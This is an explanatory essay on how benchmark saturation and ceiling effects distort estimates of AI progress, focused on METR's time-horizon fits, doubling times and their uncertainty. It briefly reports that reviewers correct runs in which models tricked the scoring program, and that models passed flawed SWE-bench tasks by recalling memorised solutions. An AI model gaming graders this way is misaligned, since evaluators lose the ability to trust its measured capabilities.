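# Ceiling effects and the estimation of AI progress trends when capability benchmarks saturate

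## What is a ceiling effect, and why does it matter for measuring AI progress?

A ceiling effect is the loss of information about ability that occurs when a test-taker gets nearly every item on a test right. Suppose two pupils both score 20 out of 20 in arithmetic. One may have struggled with the last three sums, while the other could have passed the exam for the year above. Their teacher knows that both can do sums of this kind, but cannot tell from the scores which pupil is better, or by how much. A pupil who scores 12 is easier to place, because her right and wrong answers put both a lower and an upper limit on her ability.

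A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, and the score is usually the share of tasks on which the model succeeds. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and forecasters draw trend lines through them. The scores also feed into safety decisions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) names biochemistry, cybersecurity and autonomous research as fields in which evaluations help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards. A ceiling effect occurs when successive models all score near the maximum, so that nobody can tell from the scores whether the newest is slightly or vastly more capable than the one before.

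This follows from the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. Take a benchmark of 100 equally hard tasks and a series of models, each of which improves on the last by adding one to the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). The expected scores then run 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98. The step from 27 to 50 adds 23 tasks and the step from 95 to 98 adds only three, although ability rises equally in both. Chance variation also shrinks near the top, but more slowly. The 23-task step is more than three times its standard error, the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce, while the three-task step is barely larger than its standard error.

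*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds the same idea into an economic model of testing, in which an item best separates the top systems when its difficulty is close to what they can do. It separates them equally poorly when they all pass or all fail. As models improve, the useful part of a fixed benchmark therefore shrinks towards its few hardest items. Esposito and Zhang assume this relationship rather than estimating it from scores, but it matches the arithmetic above.

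### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum and can't be told apart by their scores. MMLU, a test of general knowledge in subjects from history to genetics, became saturated within about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Differences this small could be noise, and companies have stopped reporting the result.

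*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "stagnation" for a benchmark whose top models are statistically alike but not near the maximum score. An example is a hard test on which five models all score about 30%. The models may share a weakness that the next training method removes, or the test may be too noisy or too faulty to separate them. Either way, the test still has room above 30% and may begin to separate models again. A saturated test has no such room, so better models will also score near the maximum and be hard to tell apart.

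Akhtar and colleagues also measure the crowding with a saturation index, which compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models on a benchmark with n questions. They give each score s, written as a fraction, a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/√n). The textbook formula divides by n, but they use √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't get extremely small errors. They combine the two models' errors into a standard error for the gap between their scores, then divide the gap by it to get a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

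With 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%, the standard error of the gap is 7.5 percentage points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues class values from 0.7 as high and values from 0.9 as very high, which includes this benchmark. The same two-point gap between scores of 50% and 48% gives a higher index, 0.98. The index measures how tightly the top scores cluster and has no term for their distance from the maximum, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values may occur at low scores.

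They applied the index to 60 text-based language-model benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025 and from highly cited papers. Fifteen had a high index and 14 a very high one. The combined share of these two groups rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

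The count of 29 depends on how the index uses n. When Akhtar and colleagues put n back in place of its square root, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The change can only lower the index, because it makes every standard error smaller. In the example with 95% and 93%, the index would drop from 0.93 to 0.24. On the other hand, the threshold for "high" is demanding, since it requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors, whereas two scores are usually considered statistically indistinguishable up to 1.96. "Nearly half" is a fair summary of how common crowding is on this index, but it is a poor estimate of how many benchmarks have reached their ceiling. The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also needs some care, because a larger n lowers the index for any given gap.

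### When the highest reachable score is below 100%

A benchmark can saturate well before the best models reach 100%. Some questions have a wrong answer in the key, and others are ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* also describes cultural bias and formatting errors that cause graders to reject correct answers. Even a model that solves every problem correctly will lose marks on these questions. According to Lee, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Scores of 88% to 93% were therefore already at the top of the scale.

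SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects, is the best-documented recent case. The model receives a description of each fault and must change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. Between the middle of 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could have looked like a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In many cases, the hidden tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the description never mentioned.

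If those 82 problems can't be solved fairly and the other 418 are sound, the highest score a model could fairly get is about 84%, three points above the best model's score. Even that gap is doubtful, because models had seen some of the solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, in one case by recalling a parameter from the project's release notes that the problem description left out. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, more than the six months' gain. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

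Scores on the successor's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The faults could lower scores or raise them. Only about 70% of tasks were sound, so the best model, at 80.3%, must have passed a good number of broken ones. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The highest reachable score on a faulty benchmark is therefore hard to determine even after an audit, and a forecaster who fits a curve that levels off at 100% puts the ceiling in the wrong place.

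### How quickly a hard test fills up

FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, was meant to last. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. The best FrontierMath score was 2% at the start, or 24% once OpenAI had presented o3. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%.

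The following year, models improved faster than forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts that Todd made as a member of an expert panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he missed because he had expected progress to fall part of the way back to its slower pace before 2024, and because he had thought in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the lower half of a logistic curve, equal gains in ability multiply the score by roughly the same factor. Further gains then raise it through the middle of the range in a few large steps, and a test that looked nearly impossible is saturated soon afterwards.

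Part of the jump came from Epoch AI's repair of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version, which corrected or deleted 42% of them. Todd's forecast referred to the first version, but the 94% score came after the repair. If a third of the original problems really did have fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the first version. Models did improve very fast in 2026, but the rise from 40% to 94% reflects both that improvement and a higher ceiling.

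### From scores to a rate of growth

Percentage scores are a poor way for forecasters to measure how fast AI is improving, even before a test saturates, because a ten-point gain on MMLU isn't comparable to a ten-point gain on FrontierMath. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, instead measures tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. For most tasks, these times come from human baselines, which are timed attempts by paid professionals. For the rest, METR relies on experts' estimates or on the times of people who checked the task for errors.

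A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, 50% unless another is given. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon comes from a logistic curve relating the model's successes and failures to the time the tasks take people. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

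Time horizons are all measured in hours, so horizons from different years can go on one chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the fitted trend in time horizon doubles, and forecasters use it to extrapolate the trend. Cotra (2026) did this in January in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

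Within weeks METR estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released the two models two and a half months apart, so if the earlier estimate of five hours were exact, the lower end of that interval would mean almost no progress and the upper end would mean a doubling every three weeks. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, took the result as evidence that her forecast had been too low, but put little weight on the figure because the benchmark was nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

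When a model passes every task in a suite, its scores give a lower bound on its horizon but no upper bound. Suppose that the best model of one year has a horizon of two hours, and that a year later a new model passes everything in a suite whose longest tasks take 16 hours. The new model's horizon is at least about 16 hours, so the horizon has doubled at least three times in twelve months, which means a doubling time of four months or less. But the new model would get the same scores if its horizon were 128 hours, and the doubling time would then be two months.

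## How is a doubling time computed from passes and failures?

To compute a doubling time, METR first estimates a time horizon for each model from its passes and failures. It then plots the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, added OpenAI's o3, which came out that April.

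### Timing people on the tasks

TH1, METR's first task suite, contains 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 questions that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote them to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could do almost none of the longer tasks. Another 97 are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST that take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes people 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR counts each as eight hours. A program scores every task, so the suite leaves out work whose quality only a person can judge.

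METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest questions. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. People made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which for two attempts is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Completion times are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a single slow worker distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. One of the study's main authors estimated in a later post for METR that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful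 timed attempt.

Of the 558 human attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. METR ignores the failures when it calculates human times, because many had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded those who gave up early and moved on to a task they could finish. But if a person works on a task for six hours and fails, the task would have taken them more than six hours. Ignoring such attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts in the calculation, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

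### Fitting a curve to one model's results

METR runs each model on each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in its more recent evaluations. The model works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Every run counts as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets a pass mark from human results. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores.

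Some tasks closely resemble each other. HCAST, for example, has tasks about making crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can make one size can often make the next. METR groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 has as much influence as four unrelated tasks. When METR (2026) left out the weights, horizons changed by less than 10%.

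METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's weighted passes and failures:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When a task's human time equals the horizon, the log-odds are zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by the slope. METR's software searches for the two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It fits each model separately, so one model's results don't affect another's horizon.

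*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists the results of running METR's code on 14 models. The slopes range from 0.49 for GPT-2 to 0.78 for a version of GPT-3.5, and average about 0.6. OpenAI's o1 has a slope of 0.51, and its curve gives log-odds of 2.70 for a one-minute task. The log-odds therefore reach zero after 2.70/0.51 = 5.3 doublings of one minute, or about 39 minutes, which is the horizon METR reported for o1.

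Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which is about average. The formula gives these success rates:

| Human time | Doublings above the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 | −1.8 | 14% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 60 minutes, or about 12 minutes. The curve falls slowly enough that this model would still pass one in seven attempts at eight-hour tasks. A few successes on very long tasks therefore don't prove that a model has a long horizon.

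*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a simple explanation for why success should follow a logistic curve, in which a long task is hard because it is more likely to contain one very hard step. Suppose we draw random numbers for a task in proportion to its length and for a model in proportion to its ability, and the model succeeds if it has the highest number. The chance of success then follows a logistic curve exactly, with a slope of 0.69. METR's fitted slopes are mostly a little lower, as they would be if the human times contained random errors, which flatten the curve.

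Toby Ord has proposed a different explanation, in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would pass 84% of 15-minute tasks but only 6% of four-hour ones, and its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. The two curves meet at 50% and diverge on either side, most on long tasks.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting code mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

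### The meaning of the 50% and 80% horizons

A horizon measures the time people take to do a task, not the time the model takes. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that you can understand only if you know the earlier ones.

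The person in the comparison is skilled but new to the project. When METR asked contractors to fix real problems in its own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than METR would have expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a one-hour horizon would cover only three to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well. The ratio is rough because METR tested only a handful of problems, but it is a good reason not to read an eight-hour horizon as a full day of an experienced employee's work.

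Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In follow-up research, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. When METR fitted its curve to the attempts of its human professionals, they had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because so many of them gave up, so a model with a longer horizon hasn't necessarily overtaken them.

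The 80% horizon, which describes more dependable performance, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the original study. Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so they aren't separate measurements. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model does just as well as before on short tasks.

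For work where mistakes are costly, even an 80% success rate is too low. The formula gives the model in the table a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it can't measure them without around 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors. If faulty tasks kept every model from scoring above 98%, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for all of them.

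There has also been some confusion over which tasks the 80% refers to. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon showed. The 80% horizon can therefore mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of *average* difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a *randomly chosen* task. The two definitions give the same length at 50%, but at 80% the random task must be shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

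The reanalysis took METR's figure to describe average tasks. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task version, because they fit it to the results of all tasks at each length together, so differences in difficulty already flatten it. The author then withdrew that description. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) likewise defines a horizon by the average success rate over all tasks of a given length. This leaves a large gap between 15 minutes and 0.8.

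A likely cause is that the reanalysis treats human times as exact even where METR only estimated them, so errors in those times look like differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR handled the estimated times separately and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Because the results differ this much, a published 80% horizon is at best a rough indication.

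### From horizons to a doubling time

Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour in January and a new model reaches four hours the following January. The horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months.

With more than two models, METR uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. If the logarithm is to base two, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope. METR fits the line only to frontier models, those among the most capable at their release. Otherwise, a small, cheap model released late would lower the slope even though the best models had got no worse.

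In the original study, METR fitted the line to 12 frontier models. The first, GPT-2, came out in February 2019 and had a horizon of two seconds. The last, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in about 2,250 days. Those two models alone would give one doubling every 193 days, while the line through all 12 gives 207 days, or about seven months. The estimates differ because o3 lies well above the line, which METR took as a possible sign that growth had sped up since 2024. The line otherwise fits very closely, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

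METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. Shuffling the dates among the models would leave every horizon the same, but the points would no longer lie along a line. METR therefore observed exponential growth in the finished horizons, and the logistic curve doesn't require it. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but don't dispute the growth, which they call entirely empirical. METR also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly.

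The choice of scale still affects how to interpret the growth. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, so if models pass a few more per cent of them each year, the horizon grows exponentially. But the doublings may not be equally large steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult the tasks in METR's second suite are for models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required less progress than it appears to on the chart.

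### How certain is the doubling time?

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, so some tasks appear several times and others are missing. METR refits the horizons and the line, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the doubling time, this range was 166 to 240 days. Resampling only the runs would give a range that is much too narrow, because the largest uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

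The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the doubling time. METR's TH1 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The doubling time is more precise because the models largely share the same errors. A suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's estimated horizon. If the true horizons in the earlier example were half an hour and two hours instead of one and four, the doubling time would still be six months.

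Shared errors also have little effect on forecasts. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and using a doubling time of 218 days, METR calculated that 4.8 years after o1's release, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

This reassurance fails when the error differs between short and long tasks. METR found an example when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults. It based human times on annotators' estimates, which were far too low for the easiest faults. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to faults that annotators thought would take less than 15 minutes, but its contractors needed an average of 33 minutes for four of them. The estimates for faults that take one to four hours were about right.

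The weaker models, which could fix only easy faults, therefore got horizons that were too short. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon rose from 50 seconds for Claude 3 Opus to 51 minutes for o1, or six doublings. On METR's tasks, it rose from 6.4 minutes to 39 minutes, or only 2.6 doublings. The fitted doubling times were about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's tasks.

METR ran several other checks on the original result:

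- Without the 66 shortest tasks and the models from before 2023, the doubling time was 172 days, which is within the margin of error of 207.
- METR rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or an environment that changes by itself. Models did worse on messier tasks, but on tasks of less than an hour their success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.
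- The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. This adds little, since the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon whenever slopes are equal, and the two must then grow at the same rate. The agreement shows mainly that slopes didn't change much over the years.
- Random changes to the human times, the weights and the selection of tasks and models moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon by a year or so either way from the middle of 2029. This assumes that the trend itself stays the same.

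In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including more long ones, and in November it released TH2. METR (2026) compared the first two suites and found that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, yet the doubling time since 2019 remained at 196 days. This match is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It used their old horizons in both trend lines, and points at the far end of a line strongly affect its slope. For models since 2023, all of which had new estimates, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

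ErnestScribbler tested the human times more thoroughly by carrying their uncertainty through to the end of the calculation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because METR hasn't published the necessary data. If it did, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

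## What happens to the estimate when a model passes almost every task?

METR estimates a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's fitted success curve crosses 50%. If the model passes most tasks of up to an hour and fails most that take more than four hours, the crossing falls within the range of tasks it attempted, and almost any S-shaped curve fitted to the results will cross 50% at about the same place. If the model passes nearly every task, its curve is still well above 50% at the longest tasks. The crossing then lies beyond them, where there are no results, and its position depends on the curve shape METR assumed.

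### Ten tasks of 16 hours

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten that each take people 16 hours, and a model attempts each of them once. If we already know the slope of its curve, we can solve METR's formula for the horizon:

horizon = 16 hours × 2^(log-odds of success ÷ slope)

Eight passes out of ten give odds of four to one, so the log-odds are 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings above 16 hours, or about 79 hours. The table gives the results for other numbers of passes and for a flatter and a steeper curve.

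| Passes out of ten | Horizon with slope 0.4 | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 32 hours | 26 hours | 21 hours |
| 8 | 177 hours | 79 hours | 42 hours |
| 9 | 720 hours | 203 hours | 73 hours |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

One more pass raises the estimate far more when a model already passes almost every task. With a slope of 0.6, the sixth pass adds ten hours to the horizon and the ninth adds 124. The ninth also adds more on the logarithmic scale that METR uses for its trend, at 1.4 doublings compared with 0.7 for the sixth. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR found for models since 2023, the ninth pass alone would look like six months of progress.

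Luck alone can change the estimated horizon substantially. Suppose a model's true horizon is 79 hours and it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten tasks. It will pass exactly eight only 30% of the time. It has a 20% chance of passing seven, which gives an estimate of 43 hours, and a 27% chance of passing nine, which gives 203 hours. It has an 11% chance of passing all ten.

The slope also matters more when the model passes almost every task. If it passes five of the ten tasks, the horizon is 16 hours whatever the slope. If it passes nine, the horizon is 73 hours with a slope of 1.0 and ten times as long with a slope of 0.4. The ten tasks can't show which slope is right, because the slope describes how success changes with task length and they are all equally long. METR has to estimate it from the model's results on shorter tasks, most of which are easy for the model.

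Six runs on each of ten tasks provide much less information than single runs on 60 different tasks, because a model's runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all passed or all failed. METR's curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

### The published horizons of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

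METR's real suites contain many shorter tasks, and even the best models fail some of them, so the fit usually gives a finite horizon. But the effects in the table are visible in the estimates that METR published from December 2025 onwards:

| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
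| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | above 16 hours | no precise estimate | – |

For earlier models, the ends of the interval were usually about a factor of two from the estimate. For later models, the lower end is still only 2.3 to 2.7 times below the estimate, but the upper end is farther above it. The bootstrap causes this asymmetry. The estimated horizon rises sharply when a resampled suite lacks the few long tasks that the model failed, but falls much less when the suite lacks long tasks that the model passed. In the ten-task example, a bootstrap for a model with eight passes would give an interval from 16 hours to infinity.

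A month after the Opus 4.5 result, one of the original study's main authors wrote for METR that the model's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Adding long tasks reduced the uncertainty somewhat. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval for Opus 4.6, which came out later, was wider than any before it.

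The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is within the range of task lengths in TH1.1, which has tasks of up to 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. This is good evidence that the model can do some work that takes people more than a day, but much weaker evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate's upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task.

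The estimate for Mythos Preview fell in the range where the suite has the fewest tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks had human times of 16 hours or more, and that METR therefore gave no precise figures above that length. METR added its notice about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it also added an early version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the last model on the TH1.1 chart that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed in October.

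METR maintained that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. This is consistent with the notice, because a model that passed the tasks Mythos Preview failed would clearly be better, even if METR couldn't tell whether its horizon was 50 hours or 500.

### The regularisation mistake

Between the two estimates for Opus 4.6, METR corrected the mistaken penalty on steep slopes. Penalising extreme parameter values in a fit is called regularisation, and statisticians do it when data are scarce because a few odd results can otherwise produce an extreme curve. METR's code subtracted the square of the slope from ten times the measure of how well the curve matched the results.

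This kind of penalty pulls the slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones. METR had no good reason to expect that. The penalty is still in the code, but the code now weights the fit to the data by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's horizon and shortens a weak model's. If a strong model passes eight of the ten 16-hour tasks, reducing the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 raises its horizon from 79 to 109 hours, because the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a weak model passes only two of ten one-minute tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a length below one minute, and the same change reduces its horizon from 12 seconds to nine. The change hardly affects a model that passes about half the tasks.

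The mistake therefore tended to lengthen the horizons of the newest models and shorten those of the oldest, which made growth look faster than it was. The errors in the previous section were common to all models and left the doubling time almost unchanged. This one changed the doubling time because its direction depended on where a model's horizon fell within the suite's range of task lengths. For Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the estimate by 17%, the lower end of the interval by 12% and the upper end by a third. The upper end moved most because it comes from resampled suites in which the model passed nearly all the long tasks, and the estimate depends most on the slope in those suites.

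The correction from 14.5 to 12 hours was still small compared with the remaining uncertainty. It is about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the recent rate, while the corrected interval covers more than three and a half doublings.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Failing tasks that take people a few minutes can lengthen a model's estimated horizon, because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts a failure rate of one in 300 on one-minute tasks. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that, perhaps because they misread an instruction or give the answer in the wrong format.

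METR's fitting method is very sensitive to outcomes that the curve gave a low probability. A failure with a predicted probability of one in 300 counts about eight times as much against a curve as a failure with a predicted probability of one half. A flatter curve reduces this penalty because it predicts a higher failure rate on easy tasks. With a slope of 0.4, the predicted failure rate on the one-minute task is one in 46. If the model has passed most of the long tasks, the flatter curve also crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon grows.

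In a March 2026 study for METR, Alexander Barry tested the fitting method on Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. These changes imply that the slope of the fitted curve rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7. Of the models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial fall in its 50% horizon, because the others had failed enough long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

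Opus 4.5 had already shown a similar pattern. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratio of its two horizons implies a slope of 0.41, compared with an average of about 0.6 for earlier models. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 pointed out that TH1 had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra passes there would raise a horizon considerably. Even lucky passes on tasks of eight hours or more would probably raise it further. The blogger suspected that this had happened with Opus 4.5, which still did poorly on tasks of two to four hours.

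The flat slopes may, however, be real rather than an artefact, if training has improved newer models' work on long projects without removing their occasional lapses on small ones. In that case, a single logistic curve describes these models poorly. A lapse on a three-minute task is weak evidence about whether a model can finish a 30-hour one, but it affects the fitted success rates for both.

### Curves that level off below 100%

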